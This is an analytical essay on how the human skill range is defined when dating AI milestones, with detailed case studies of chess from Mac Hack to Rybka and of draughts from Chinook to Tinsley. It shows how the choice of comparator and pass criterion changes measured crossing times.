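# Where the human skill range starts and ends: how AI milestones are defined and how the choice changes measured crossing times

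## The human skill range and the time AI takes to cross it

The human skill range on a task, such as playing chess, reading an eye scan or proving a theorem, is the span of performance from some weak human level to some strong one. The crossing time is how long AI takes to improve from the weak level to the strong one. Forecasters of AI progress care about it because it affects how much warning people get. People have time to watch and adjust during a crossing of several decades, but almost none if AI goes from barely useful to better than every expert in a few weeks. Published crossing times run from three years to nearly fifty. Some of that spread comes from differences between tasks, and the rest comes from how researchers decided which humans to count as weak, which to count as strong, and what counts as beating them.

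### The narrow-range argument

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, explains a scale of intelligence he used to draw in his lectures. It starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, continues far beyond any human, and places the "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point. In everyday life, those two seem to mark the ends of the scale. Yudkowsky puts them close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with only minor genetic differences between them, whereas the step from chimpanzee to human is a much larger change.

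That essay is about the distance between brain designs and doesn't forecast how fast engineers would cover it. Yudkowsky linked the idea to speed in another passage, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, where he wrote that AI might make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence purely as the result of anthropomorphism", because people mistake two neighbouring points for the ends of the scale. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with hypothetical dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, for all anyone knows it could match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

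Getting from the drawing to those dates requires a further premise, that a small difference in brain design takes little engineering effort to bridge. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, disputes that premise with an analogy. In a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some go hundreds of miles an hour while others crawl because a part is broken. The similarity between the fast and slow cars doesn't mean that an inventor whose home-made car has nearly caught up with the slowest will soon match the fastest. A broken fuel tank can be fixed in an afternoon only because someone has already designed the rocket car. Human brains may vary in the same way. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, then the balance between new mutations and natural selection sets the width of the human range, and that width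 doesn't show how hard it is to design something better.

A reader of Grace's post asked whether computers might also quickly become better copies of a given design. Grace answered that the best AI of the day is by definition the best anyone has managed to build, so it would be odd for researchers to have a good design but only broken copies of it. This reply works well for a mature field with many competent engineers, but it is weaker where a new method has just arrived and nobody has tuned it yet. Either way, Grace's argument only removes a reason to expect a fast crossing, and showing that crossings are slow would take evidence.

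### The evidence from games

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reported that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion. An Elo rating measures playing strength, and it rises or falls after each game according to whether the player did better or worse than the ratings predicted. The difference between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points each will score. Equally rated players are expected to score half each, while a player rated 200 higher than the opponent is expected to score about 76%, and one rated 400 higher about 91%. The scale has no natural zero, so a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players whose games produced it.

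On the same page, AI Impacts reports that Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the distance from beginner to top professional, and that draughts programs took about 40 years to go from respectable amateur to world class. For the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it had data only for the last stretch, from the lower champions to the best player, which took two or three years. It guessed that crossing the whole range took a decade or more. AI Impacts acknowledged that nearly all its good cases were board games.

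The same page has figures on how much human performance varies. In one set of research laboratories, the most productive scientists produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. The gap is much smaller on other measures. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people and often found a ratio of only two or three to one. Neither figure converts into years of engineering, so the dated histories of actual programs are better evidence of how long AI takes to cross the human range.

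Even so, they may not carry over to more general systems. Grace gave some reasons in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015). A chess program gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of its hardware. Grace made a rough estimate of the equivalent gain for brains. Doubling brain size is an increase of about seven standard deviations, and brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, so a doubling should raise intelligence by roughly two standard deviations. One author on chess talent equates that to 300 Elo points. If AI came to scale as brains do, it could cross the range several times faster than chess programs did. Grace thought every step of this estimate was doubtful and left the question open.

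A commenter on her post argues that a strong chess player is both clever and highly trained, while a weak one may lack only the training. The forty years in chess might then mostly measure the gap between untrained and trained people, and have little bearing on the gap between village idiot and Einstein. This seems right, and it limits what chess can show about general intelligence. The figure is still valid as a measure of chess skill, because employers and opponents face the skill a person has, whatever its source.

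### Alexander's attempt to reconcile the two views

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and then AI Impacts' data too, so he looked for a theory that would fit both. He thought harmful mutations explain why humans vary, but not why the gap between a mouse and an average person isn't much larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

He also suggested that the brain may have immense power that most people cannot direct at chess, like a child with an expensive gaming computer who is only allowed to run *Minecraft* and has to build a calculator out of blocks. A bad player would then be using almost none of that power. But if so, humans should all be about equally good at things brains evolved to do, such as steering around objects, yet self-driving cars at the time seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. He also believed that AI is far above humans at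 some parts of a task and far below at others, so that it is human-level only on average, but he still found it strange that the average fell within the human range so often.

One of his readers answered that last puzzle by suggesting that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both sides have a chance. There was no decades-long series of matches in compiling spreadsheets, for example. Grace had similarly noticed that the clearest fast crossings she knew of were in arithmetic and other easy or narrow problems. Recorded crossing times are therefore likely to come from tasks where the crossing was slow.

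In the theory Alexander ended up preferring, the human range really is wide. He invented a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that gained four points a year would match the chimpanzee after five years, reach the village idiot seven and a half years later, and take another 37.5 years to reach Einstein. If the theory is right, slow crossings like those in chess and Go are to be expected. Alexander also pointed out a less comforting implication, that if evolution stretched intelligence that far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. The theory is a guess and the scores are made up, but they show that a wide human range is compatible with a vast space above Einstein.

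### The argument over language models

The dispute returned once large language models could hold a conversation and do schoolwork. In 2025 Yudkowsky wrote that he had underestimated the distance, and he confirmed that he meant the time from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He conceded little, though, writing that this stretch was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey and that AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

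Those two remarks imply different start dates for the crossing. Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, which allows a start as early as 2020. Counting from the 2024 models, the crossing had lasted about a year. Others in the exchange doubted that it had started, because models could not yet do the whole job of even a poor professional without help, though they might beat that professional at most of its parts. Some thought the models had passed Einstein in some respects and remained below the village idiot in others. Several people said the forecasts they remembered from the 2000s were for a crossing of days or weeks, so even a single year would count as slow.

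The participants in the exchange disagreed about which human the models had caught up with and when, not about what the models could do on any given test. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a reason to think that question has no answer for intelligence as a whole. Ranking minds on a single scale requires listing the kinds of task, weighting them and combining the scores, and for any scheme that does this, another that is about equally plausible gives a very different ranking. An AI that is superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others therefore has no particular place between village idiot and Einstein. A crossing time can still have a definite value for one task with one measure, where this problem largely disappears.

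### What a crossing time depends on

For a single task, the start point is the human level at which AI enters the range, such as a beginner or a median amateur. The end point is the level at which AI leaves it, such as a typical professional or the world champion. Crossing time is the time between AI first passing the start point and first passing the end point. It covers the progress of the whole field rather than one program. A program that teaches itself a game may go from random moves to mastery within hours in a single training run, but crossing time includes the decades of research that made the run possible.

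Each end of the range needs a comparator, meaning the person or group that the AI has to match. A comparator such as "the median human" needs a specified population, because the median adult, the median person who practises a skill and the median person who earns a living by it can differ greatly in ability. In most countries the median adult has never learned Go and would lose to nearly any program that makes legal moves. AI Impacts gives the example of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Those entrants were already good at mathematics, yet a program that submitted blank pages would have tied with the bottom third of them. Surveys of AI researchers describe comparators in words and graded capability scales use percentiles, but percentiles also need a specified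 population.

The top of the range is also ambiguous. "The best human" may mean the strongest player alive or the strongest on record, and a typical expert is a much lower bar than either.

The next choice is the pass criterion, the result that counts as reaching the comparator. It might be winning one game, winning a match, winning half of all games or having a higher rating. A program can meet one of these criteria years before another. For example, a program rated 200 points below a champion should score about 24% against that champion. In a six-game match with no draws and independent games, it has an 81% chance of winning at least one game but only about a 3% chance of winning the match. It would therefore probably meet the one-game criterion in its first match, despite being clearly the weaker player.

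A participant in the online discussion *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* suggested reporting two people instead of one: the highest-ranked person whom the AI beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats the AI more than 60% of the time. If Elo ratings fully predicted results and games had no draws, these would be the same person, rated about 70 points above the AI. A wide gap between the two would be a sign that some humans have found a weakness in the AI that its rating doesn't reflect.

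For many tasks, the records are too sparse for such refinements. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up a question from AI Impacts, found that developers test some programs only against experts, so no one can date when AI passed a beginner or an average person on the basis of those programs.

### How much a choice of end point matters

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let S be the start point and E the end point, in whatever units measure performance, and suppose AI gains a steady r points a year. The crossing time is then

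(E − S) / r years.

Moving either end point outwards by d points adds d/r years to the crossing time, and moving it inwards subtracts the same amount. On Alexander's invented scale, with r at four points a year, the crossing from village idiot to Einstein takes 37.5 years. Starting from the average person instead moves the lower end point inwards by 50 points, which shortens the crossing by 12.5 years to 25.

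AI Impacts' first chess figure, a climb of 1,500 points in forty years, gives a more realistic rate of 37.5 points a year. The group started its count at 1300, although it put a beginner at about 800. Starting at 800 would add about thirteen years at that rate. The pass criterion also changes the crossing time. A program rated 200 points below a champion can already win an occasional game, but it would take more than five years at the same rate to become the champion's equal.

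AI progress is seldom steady, so the effect of moving an end point depends on how fast AI was improving near it. When progress was slow, a small change of comparator shifts the measured crossing time by many years. But if a new method brought several hundred points within months, AI may surpass a typical professional and a world champion in the same year, so the choice between them hardly matters.

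### The AI Impacts series

In October 2020, AI Impacts returned to the subject with a series of short pages, one for each task, such as *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Grace wrote that page and the ones on Go and English draughts (checkers). Her colleague Rick Korzekwa covered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the strategy video game StarCraft. Aysja Johnson covered diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the retina.

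| Task | Start point | End point | Dates | Crossing time as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, Elo 800 | Highest human rating | 1957–2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, 30 kyu (the lowest rank) | Top-ranked player | before 1987–2017 | more than 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | World champion | about 1956–1994 | about 38 years |
| StarCraft | Someone who recently learned the game | Strong professional | 1998–2018 | about 21 years |
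| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert level | Eye specialists | 1996–2016 | about 10 years |
| ImageNet | Median of five untrained people | Better of two trained people | 2012–2015 | 3 years |

Two of the stated figures don't match the dates given for them. The StarCraft figure is slightly off and should be twenty years. The diabetic retinopathy figure is further off, because Johnson gives ten years but 1996 to late 2016 is twenty. That crossing also covers only the top of the human range, and would presumably have taken longer if it had started at the level of a layperson.

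The rows also measure different things. In chess, the AI had to exceed the highest rating any human had reached. In StarCraft it had to beat one strong professional, and on ImageNet it had to outscore one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures. The chess crossing took sixteen times as long as the ImageNet one, but because the endpoints differ, this ratio doesn't show how much faster AI learned to see. The chess figure also grew from 40 years to 49 between the group's two attempts, chiefly because the second started at a rating of 800. The formula predicts 53 years from that change alone, which is fairly close for a rule that assumes steady progress.

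### Who is a beginner?

Most of the start points in the table amount to "beginner", which can mean a person who has never tried the task, a person who has just learned the rules or a weak player who plays every week. The shared label makes the start points look more alike than the end points.

Someone who has never tried chess cannot reliably make a legal move. A program surpasses that person as soon as it can play a complete game, so starting the human range there makes the crossing time close to the age of the field. AI Impacts observes that on most tasks some humans perform as badly as possible, so the literal bottom of the human range can't serve as a threshold on those tasks. Untrained people are much harder to beat on ImageNet. All five of Korzekwa's volunteers had been looking at objects since birth but lacked practice with the categories.

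A person who has just learned the rules is a better marker for the start of the human range in a game, because most players pass through that stage and a program can be tested against people in it. But players may move past that stage within a few weeks, and a rating list may never record it, because people who have just learned a game seldom enter rated tournaments. Korzekwa's date for StarCraft rests on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. Grace's date for beginner-level Go rests on informed guesses, partly because early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments.

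Weak regular players leave records, which is a practical reason to prefer them as the comparator. But regular players liked the game enough to stay with it, and many people who learned the rules and gave up were worse. Starting the range at weak regular players therefore sets a higher start point, which AI reaches later, so the measured crossing time is shorter.

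## Chess: beginner, master, champion and top rating

Chess is the easiest game in which to compare rival definitions, because programs have entered human tournaments since 1967 and players already had names for the levels between novice and champion. AI Impacts' figure of 49 years depends on two dates, 1957 and 2006, and there is a reasonable case for changing either.

### The two dates behind the 49 years

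AI Impacts took its starting point, an Elo rating of 800 for a beginner, from an encyclopedia article that also puts the average player at 1500 and professional level at 2200. The group found no transparent source for the strength of the earliest programs, so it relied on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a machine at about 800 in 1957 without a source. The machine was probably the Bernstein program, the first that could play complete games of chess. If so, the first program to play complete games was already at beginner level.

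A graph in a 2002 magazine article by Stephen Coles shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, which would lengthen the crossing to at least 56 years. Grace preferred Moravec's graph because it seemed more reliable and she wanted to err towards a narrow human range. Coles's point is also doubtful because no computer could yet play a full game in 1950, so none could have earned a rating.

The end date comes from the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against each other. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2, running on an ordinary personal computer, reached 2902 on that list. The highest human rating by then was Garry Kasparov's 2851.

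### Starting from a measured rating

No known tournament results support the 800 in Moravec's graph. The earliest documented rating belongs to Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017) reproduces the report on the program's debut in January 1967. Mac Hack VI lost four games, drew one against a player rated 1365, and received a provisional rating of 1239. The US federation listed it at 1338 in June and 1493 later that year. Both ratings were still provisional, so part of the rise may be the rating adjusting to the program's real strength.

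The tournament director called Mac Hack a beginner, but it was 439 points stronger than a beginner as AI Impacts defines one. Counting from Mac Hack's debut shortens the crossing from 49 years to 39.

A program might have earned a similar rating earlier if someone had entered one in a tournament, but probably not much earlier. In an article for ChessBase, Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who has written champion game programs, describes progress in the 1950s and 1960s as slow and calls Mac Hack a breakthrough.

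Accounts of Mac Hack's strength differ. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* puts it at 1400 in 1967, the level of a good high-school player, while Greenblatt remembered an official rating of 1523. *MacHack Attack* gives 1529 for the end of 1968 and says the average rating in the US federation was about 1500. By 1968, then, a program had caught up with the average tournament player, and a crossing measured from that point lasts 38 years.

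### Ending at Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, called it the first match victory by a computer over a reigning champion. If the crossing ended with that match, it took 40 years. AI Impacts rejected that end date because winning a match doesn't prove that the machine had the higher rating.

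The match scores support the group's caution. Under the Elo formula, scoring 3.5 out of six implies a rating advantage of about 58 points, but with only six games, the standard error on that estimate is roughly 100 points. Kasparov had also beaten an earlier version of the machine 4–2 in 1996, so he was ahead 6.5–5.5 over the two matches.

Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, tried to get around the shortage of games by rating the players' moves against the analysis of Rybka 3, a later program. On this measure, Deep Blue played at 2850 in the 1997 match and Kasparov at 2585, each with an error margin of about 200 points or more. But the same method puts Deep Blue about 300 points ahead in the 1996 match, which it lost. Regan warns that the method measures similarity to Rybka 3, which may favour another computer. A chart Moravec published in 1998 puts Deep Blue at only 2700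 to 2750, below Kasparov. The evidence doesn't settle which of them was stronger in 1997.

IBM retired the machine, and the programs that came after it did not immediately dominate. Regan's table of matches lists a 4–4 draw between Deep Fritz and Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and Kasparov's draws with Deep Junior and Fritz X3D in 2003. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, 4–2. The match results alone, without the Swedish list, therefore also give about 2006 as the date when the best humans could no longer hold the best programs to a draw.

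### Which best human?

AI Impacts compared Rybka with Kasparov's peak, the highest human rating achieved up to 2006. The crossing time is the same if the comparison is with Veselin Topalov, the world number one at the time, who was rated 2813 in July 2006, or with today's record, the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The top program's rating on the Swedish list was 2808 at the end of 2005 and 2902 at the end of 2006, so it passed all three human ratings within a year. The association tested both leading programs on the same type of computer, so the jump came from better software.

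Using Bobby Fischer's peak rating of 2785 as the threshold would have made more difference. It is only 66 points below Kasparov's peak, but the top program on the list passed it in 2003, three years before Rybka passed Kasparov's. Programs gained just 17 points on the list between the end of 2003 and the end of 2005.

Carlsen's rating is the hardest of these end points to justify for 2006, because no human had reached it by then. AI Impacts adds that his record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, since top players learn from them. A human benchmark that rises because of AI makes the crossing look longer than it was. Using the best human so far as the end point avoids this problem if the crossing ends before players have learned much from the programs.

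### How far to trust the Swedish list

Chess engines and people are rated in separate pools, so the Swedish association SSDF needed games between engines and people to set the general level of its engine list (*Who is responsible for "The Swedish Rating List"?*).

The association repeatedly found that it had set its rating level too high. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records six reductions between 1985 and 1989 and another of 100 points in 2000, about 280 points altogether, and no increases. Until the 2000 cut, the level depended on 337 games between Swedish players and much weaker machines, played from 1987 to 1991.

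The statistician Jeff Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, argued that the programs' ratings had started to drift upwards again. A program that searches slightly deeper than its predecessor finds everything the older program finds, and so beats it regularly. The extra depth helps less against humans, who don't calculate nearly so far ahead. The list's leaders had gained about 200 points in the three years after the cut, but programs' results against humans had improved by only 62 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003. Sonas found that even this gain came from games against weaker players.

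The end date depends on how accurate the ratings are. If the cut in 2000 was a mistake and every later rating should be 100 points higher, the top program passed 2851 in 2002, which makes the crossing 45 years. If the ratings were instead 100 points too high by 2006, the date moves to 2008 and the crossing becomes 51 years. Sonas's figures for games against humans suggest a slightly later date of around 2009, when programs would have reached Kasparov's peak if they started at about 2709 in the early 2000s and gained 62 points every three years.

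Results against people suggest that progress was faster than that. In 2005 the machine Hydra scored 5.5 out of 6 against the English grandmaster Michael Adams, about the score expected of a player rated 400 Elo points higher. Six games are too few for a precise rating, but Adams was one of the world's leading players and the margin was very large. This result and Kramnik's defeat the next year make 2006 a reasonable date, though possibly a slightly late one.

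Programs kept improving after they left the human range. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' page gives 11 years of superhuman progress, but the text below it gives at least 14, and the later wiki version repeats the mismatch. The page is from 2020 and dates the crossing to 2006, so 14 is correct. The Swedish list continued until the end of 2023, when its top program was rated 3586, so it records 17 years of superhuman play.

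### Testing the steady-rate formula

The gain from 800 to 2851 is 2,051 points over 49 years, an average of about 42 points a year. By the d/r rule, the 700 points between AI Impacts' "average player" at 1500 and its "professional" at 2200 should have taken about 17 years, from roughly 1974 to 1990.

Mac Hack had reached 1500 by 1968. The usual threshold for a master is 2200, and the first program with an official master's rating was Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories. Writers have dated the achievement to 1981, 1982 and 1983. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between provisional and established ratings. *Chess and Informatics* credits a rival program, Cray Blitz, with the first master rating in 1981, shortly before Belle. Cray Blitz's programmer, Robert Hyatt, recalled in *Question about Program called Belle* that an official rating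 required at least 24 games and that Cray Blitz was still about five games short when Belle received its certificate at the 1983 world computer championship.

The rating came before the certificate. A Computer History Museum catalogue entry dates the rating to 1982, and the writer Dana Mackenzie, who played Belle in February 1983, notes that Belle had recently become the first computer master. The best estimate is therefore 1982.

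Programs took about 14 years to go from average player to master, fairly close to the 17 the formula predicts. The formula predicts the dates poorly, because programs reached 1500 about six years ahead of the steady line and 2200 about eight years ahead. They gained about 64 points a year up to 1968, 50 a year from then until 1982, and only 27 a year between Belle and Rybka. At that last rate, raising the end point by 100 points would add nearly four years to the crossing, compared with less than two and a half at the 49-year average rate.

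Part of this slowdown comes from a change in the kind of machine. Belle was special-purpose hardware in a research laboratory, whereas Rybka was a program for home computers. On the Swedish list, which concentrated on machines and programs that people could buy, no year-end leader exceeded 2200 until 1993. The Swedish association estimated that US ratings ran about 150 points above Swedish ones, so Belle's 2200 was equivalent to roughly 2050 on the Swedish list. The list's leaders passed that level in 1990, so even on the adjusted scale Belle was about eight years ahead of commercial machines and programs.

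A rating of 2200 is also low for a "professional". Regan gives 2400 as the rating required for international master and 2500 for grandmaster, the highest title. The typical person who makes a living playing chess is probably closer to those levels than to 2200, so 1982 is too early a date for AI passing the typical professional.

### David Levy's bet

The dates so far depend on which events people chose in hindsight to count. In two cases, people set a milestone before anyone knew when a machine would reach it.

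The earlier one began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), David Levy, the reigning Scottish champion, had just won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, when McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half. Some later accounts, including Regan's, list Allen Newell among the bettors, but Levy's own account does not.

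According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977 because no program was good enough. In 1978 he beat the strongest program, Chess 4.7, by 4.5–1.5 and won his bet. The program won a game, which *Chess and Informatics* describes as the first win by a computer over a master. Levy might have lost the bet if its terms had required the program to win only one game.

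Mac Hack was rated about 1529 at the end of 1968, and Levy's international rating a few years later was 2380. To close that gap in ten years, as McCarthy forecast, programs would have had to gain 85 points a year, twice the long-run average of 42. At the average rate, closing it would have taken about 20 years, until the end of 1988. Deep Thought, a machine built by students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0 in 1989. Allowing for the difference between US and international ratings would make the predicted date about two years later, so the close match is partly luck.

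Levy may have been a weaker player by then. Regan's analysis of his moves puts his rating at 2280 for the 1978 match and 1820 for 1989, though the error margins overlap. If a named opponent gets rusty or retires, beating them no longer shows the skill it did when the bet was made. A fixed rating avoids this problem, although the population of rated players may change.

### The Fredkin Prize

Edward Fredkin established a three-stage prize for computer chess in 1980. The first stage paid $5,000 for reaching a master rating and went to Thompson and Condon for Belle. *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery* (Amarel, 1984) described that award as recent in January 1984. The last stage paid $100,000 for beating the world champion. Deep Blue's creators, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, received it in the summer of 1997 (*IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*, Los Angeles Times).

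Accounts of the $10,000 middle stage disagree about what the winner had to do. Chess Programming Wiki says the prize was for reaching international master status, while Time says it required a grandmaster rating. Hsu, one of Deep Thought's builders, stated the actual rule when he claimed the prize in AIList Digest (1988): a performance above 2500 over 25 consecutive games. Those games were rated on the US scale, which Hsu put 70 to 100 points above the international one. A US rating of 2500 therefore equalled only about 2400 to 2430 internationally, which is an international master's level, although 2500 on the international scale would be a grandmaster's rating. Both descriptions are understandable, but the levels they describe differ by about 100 points.

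Deep Thought's performance rating over the 25 games was about 2660. In November 1988 it tied for first place in a strong tournament in California and beat Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster with an international rating of 2560. The team received the prize in 1989.

Two other results from 1988 show why a rule based on 25 games was better than one based on titles. That September, Hitech, another Carnegie Mellon machine, beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker by 3.5–0.5. Its creator, Hans Berliner, wrote in *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match* that this was the first time a machine had defeated a grandmaster, but acknowledged that Denker was less active than in his best years. Denker's rating had fallen to 2410, almost the same as Hitech's 2407. A month earlier, Deep Thought had beaten Igor Ivanov, who held only the lower title of international master. Berliner (1989) wrote in *Deep Thought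 Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* that people generally thought Ivanov was as strong as the average grandmaster. A rule based on titles would have counted the win over Denker but not the one over Ivanov, even though Ivanov was the harder opponent.

AI took between 14 and 15 years to go from master to champion. About six years passed between Belle's rating in 1982 and Deep Thought's qualifying games, and another eight and a half before Deep Blue's victory. The steady-rate formula fits these stages well if all ratings are on the US scale, where Hsu put Kasparov at 2830 to 2860 in 1988. It predicts seven years for the first stage and eight or nine for the second. If Deep Blue really was Kasparov's equal in 1997, research machines hardly slowed down after reaching master level, and most of the apparent slowdown before Rybka comes from switching to home computers and a different rating list.

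Researchers at the time disagreed about whether a machine would soon be good enough to become world champion. Regan recounts that Berliner and colleagues concluded from experiments in 1989 that searching deeper, without adding chess knowledge, would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu and his colleagues projected that a deep enough search would reach a rating of 3400. Deep Blue ended up between the two forecasts. Experts knew that a machine had just passed 2500, but they evidently could not tell from that whether the remaining progress would take a few years or several decades.

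### The crossing time under each definition

The table combines the start and end points, rounding each to a calendar year. Master and 2500 are levels on the US scale.

| End point | From 800 on Moravec's graph (1957) | From Mac Hack's debut at 1239 (1967) | From the average tournament player, 1500 (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's rating (1982) | 25 years | 15 years | 14 years |
| 2500 over 25 games (1988) | 31 years | 21 years | 20 years |
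| Match win over the world champion (1997) | 40 years | 30 years | 29 years |
| Program rated above the human record (2006) | 49 years | 39 years | 38 years |

The longest of the twelve crossing times is three and a half times the shortest, although all twelve come from the same game and largely the same history. The choice of end point affects the crossing time more than the choice of start point, with a difference of 24 years between the top and bottom rows and 11 years between the first and last columns.

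For the question AI Impacts asked, when programs became better than any human, 2006 is a better answer than 1997. The published start date is less well supported, because it depends on one unsourced point on a graph. Starting from a tournament result in 1967 gives a crossing of 39 years, ten fewer than the published figure. For a question about jobs or expert advice, the 2500 row is more relevant, because most people who hire a chess professional don't hire the world champion. By that definition, the crossing took 20 to 30 years.

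## Draughts: a champion who was never beaten

The end date for English draughts depends on one player, Marion Tinsley, whereas in chess any of several players could serve as the best human without changing the date. AI Impacts dates superhuman play in draughts to August 1994, when the program Chinook took the man-machine world title from Tinsley. Chinook did so without beating him, since all six games were draws and Tinsley then withdrew because of illness. The published crossing time of about 38 years runs from 1956 to that match.

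### Tinsley's lead over everyone else

Jonathan Schaeffer led the team at the University of Alberta that built Chinook. In *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) counted seven losses in thousands of games over the last 45 years of Tinsley's life, two of them to Chinook. Tinsley won all nine of his world championship matches. After 1950 he won outright every tournament he entered except his last, where he tied with Chinook and Don Lafferty.

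Match scores understate Tinsley's lead because strong draughts players draw most of their games. In 1987 he beat Lafferty, whom the Chinook team considered the second-strongest human, with two wins and 36 draws. Under the Elo formula, that score implies an advantage of only 18 points. But Schaeffer says that in old age Tinsley won as many games as he needed and then drew the rest, sometimes settling for a draw from a winning position. A player only 18 points ahead would also have lost a match now and then.

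### From second place to the title

Chinook could first be said to have left the human range in 1990, a year after the project began, when it came second to Tinsley in the US National Open without losing a game. That event chose the challenger for the world title. Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues (1992), in *A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program*, noted that no program had previously qualified to challenge a human world champion for the title. Tinsley beat Chinook by only 7.5–6.5 in an exhibition match in December 1990.

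Even after one good tournament, Chinook could still lose to players other than Tinsley. Schaeffer recalls in *Man Versus Machine* that in July 1992 it beat Lafferty in one tournament match and lost to him in another. It then lost its first two matches at the US Open, the week before it was due to play Tinsley for the title. The team traced the trouble to an old programming error and fixed it. Schaeffer still predicted that Tinsley would win 4–0 or 5–1, and privately feared worse.

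Tinsley won the 1992 match with four wins, two losses and 33 draws, again an advantage of about 18 Elo points. Chinook therefore did about as well against him as Lafferty had five years earlier. The standard error on the estimate is about 22 points, so even 39 games were too few to show which player was stronger.

Tinsley resigned the 1994 rematch and the title after six of the 20 scheduled games, which is why Schaeffer (2019) called the victory "bittersweet". Doctors diagnosed Tinsley with cancer about a week after he resigned, and he died in April 1995. The team's own chronology, the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, attributes the win to "human frailty".

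Those six draws are weak evidence that Chinook had caught up. In 1992, 33 of the 39 games between the two were drawn. If each game in 1994 independently had the same chance of a draw, six draws in a row would happen about 37% of the time, even if the program had not improved. AI Impacts lists 1994 as the start of superhuman play in its summary table, but concludes in the text only that Chinook was close to the best player that year.

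The word "champion" is ambiguous here too. The game's two governing bodies refused to let a machine compete for the human title, so Tinsley resigned it to play Chinook, and they created a separate man-machine championship. Derek Oldbury then became the official human champion. Chinook beat Oldbury in April 1994 with three wins and nine draws, four months before it met Tinsley in Boston. A forecast that a program would beat "the world champion" would have come true that April, although Tinsley was still playing and the governing bodies had named him champion emeritus.

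### Beating the next-best player

One way to avoid depending on Tinsley is to use the date when a program beat the player below him. AI Impacts, in its earlier page on the range of human intelligence, states that in 1994 Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever. If that player was Lafferty, the date is wrong. After Tinsley withdrew, Lafferty replaced him for a 20-game match, which the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* records as one win each and 18 draws. Chinook beat Lafferty in January 1995, with one win and 31 draws.

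A single win in 32 games is a thin margin, so Chinook's record against all strong opponents is better evidence. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) reports that the program had lost only one of its last 242 games against the world's strongest players, with more than 220 of those games against grandmasters. Chinook played its last tournament in 1996 and finished far ahead of the best players in the United States. By then it was clearly stronger than any living human. It is harder to say whether it was stronger than Tinsley at his best, because its loss rate of one in 242 was no better than his, although he played many of his games against weaker opponents.

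Tinsley probably lengthened the crossing by four to six years, counting from Chinook's second place in 1990 to either the forfeited match or the 1996 tournament. The delay was short because the program was improving quickly. Chinook lost seven of 99 tournament and match games in 1992, but only one of 152 against masters and grandmasters in 1994 and 1995. By the d/r rule, the same lead would have added many more years if programs had still been improving as slowly as in the 1970s.

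An outlier also makes the end date harder to establish, because it depends on games against one person. Tinsley died in April 1995, so no more could be played.

### The weak solution of 2007

On 29 April 2007, Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta addressed the question another way by announcing a proof that draughts is a draw with best play. A program that plays perfectly can therefore never lose to anyone, including Tinsley.

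In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) describe a search from both ends of the game. Working backwards, they started with one-piece positions, where the result is obvious. They used those to label every two-piece position as a win, loss or draw, then every three-piece position, and so on up to ten pieces, for a total of 39 trillion positions. Working forwards, they searched from the starting position until the lines of play reached labelled positions. The rule that a player must capture whenever possible helped because it quickly clears the board.

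The game has about 500 billion billion possible positions. Proving that a player can always draw requires only one adequate reply to each move the opponent might make, so the proof could skip most of them. The forward search covered roughly 100 trillion positions.

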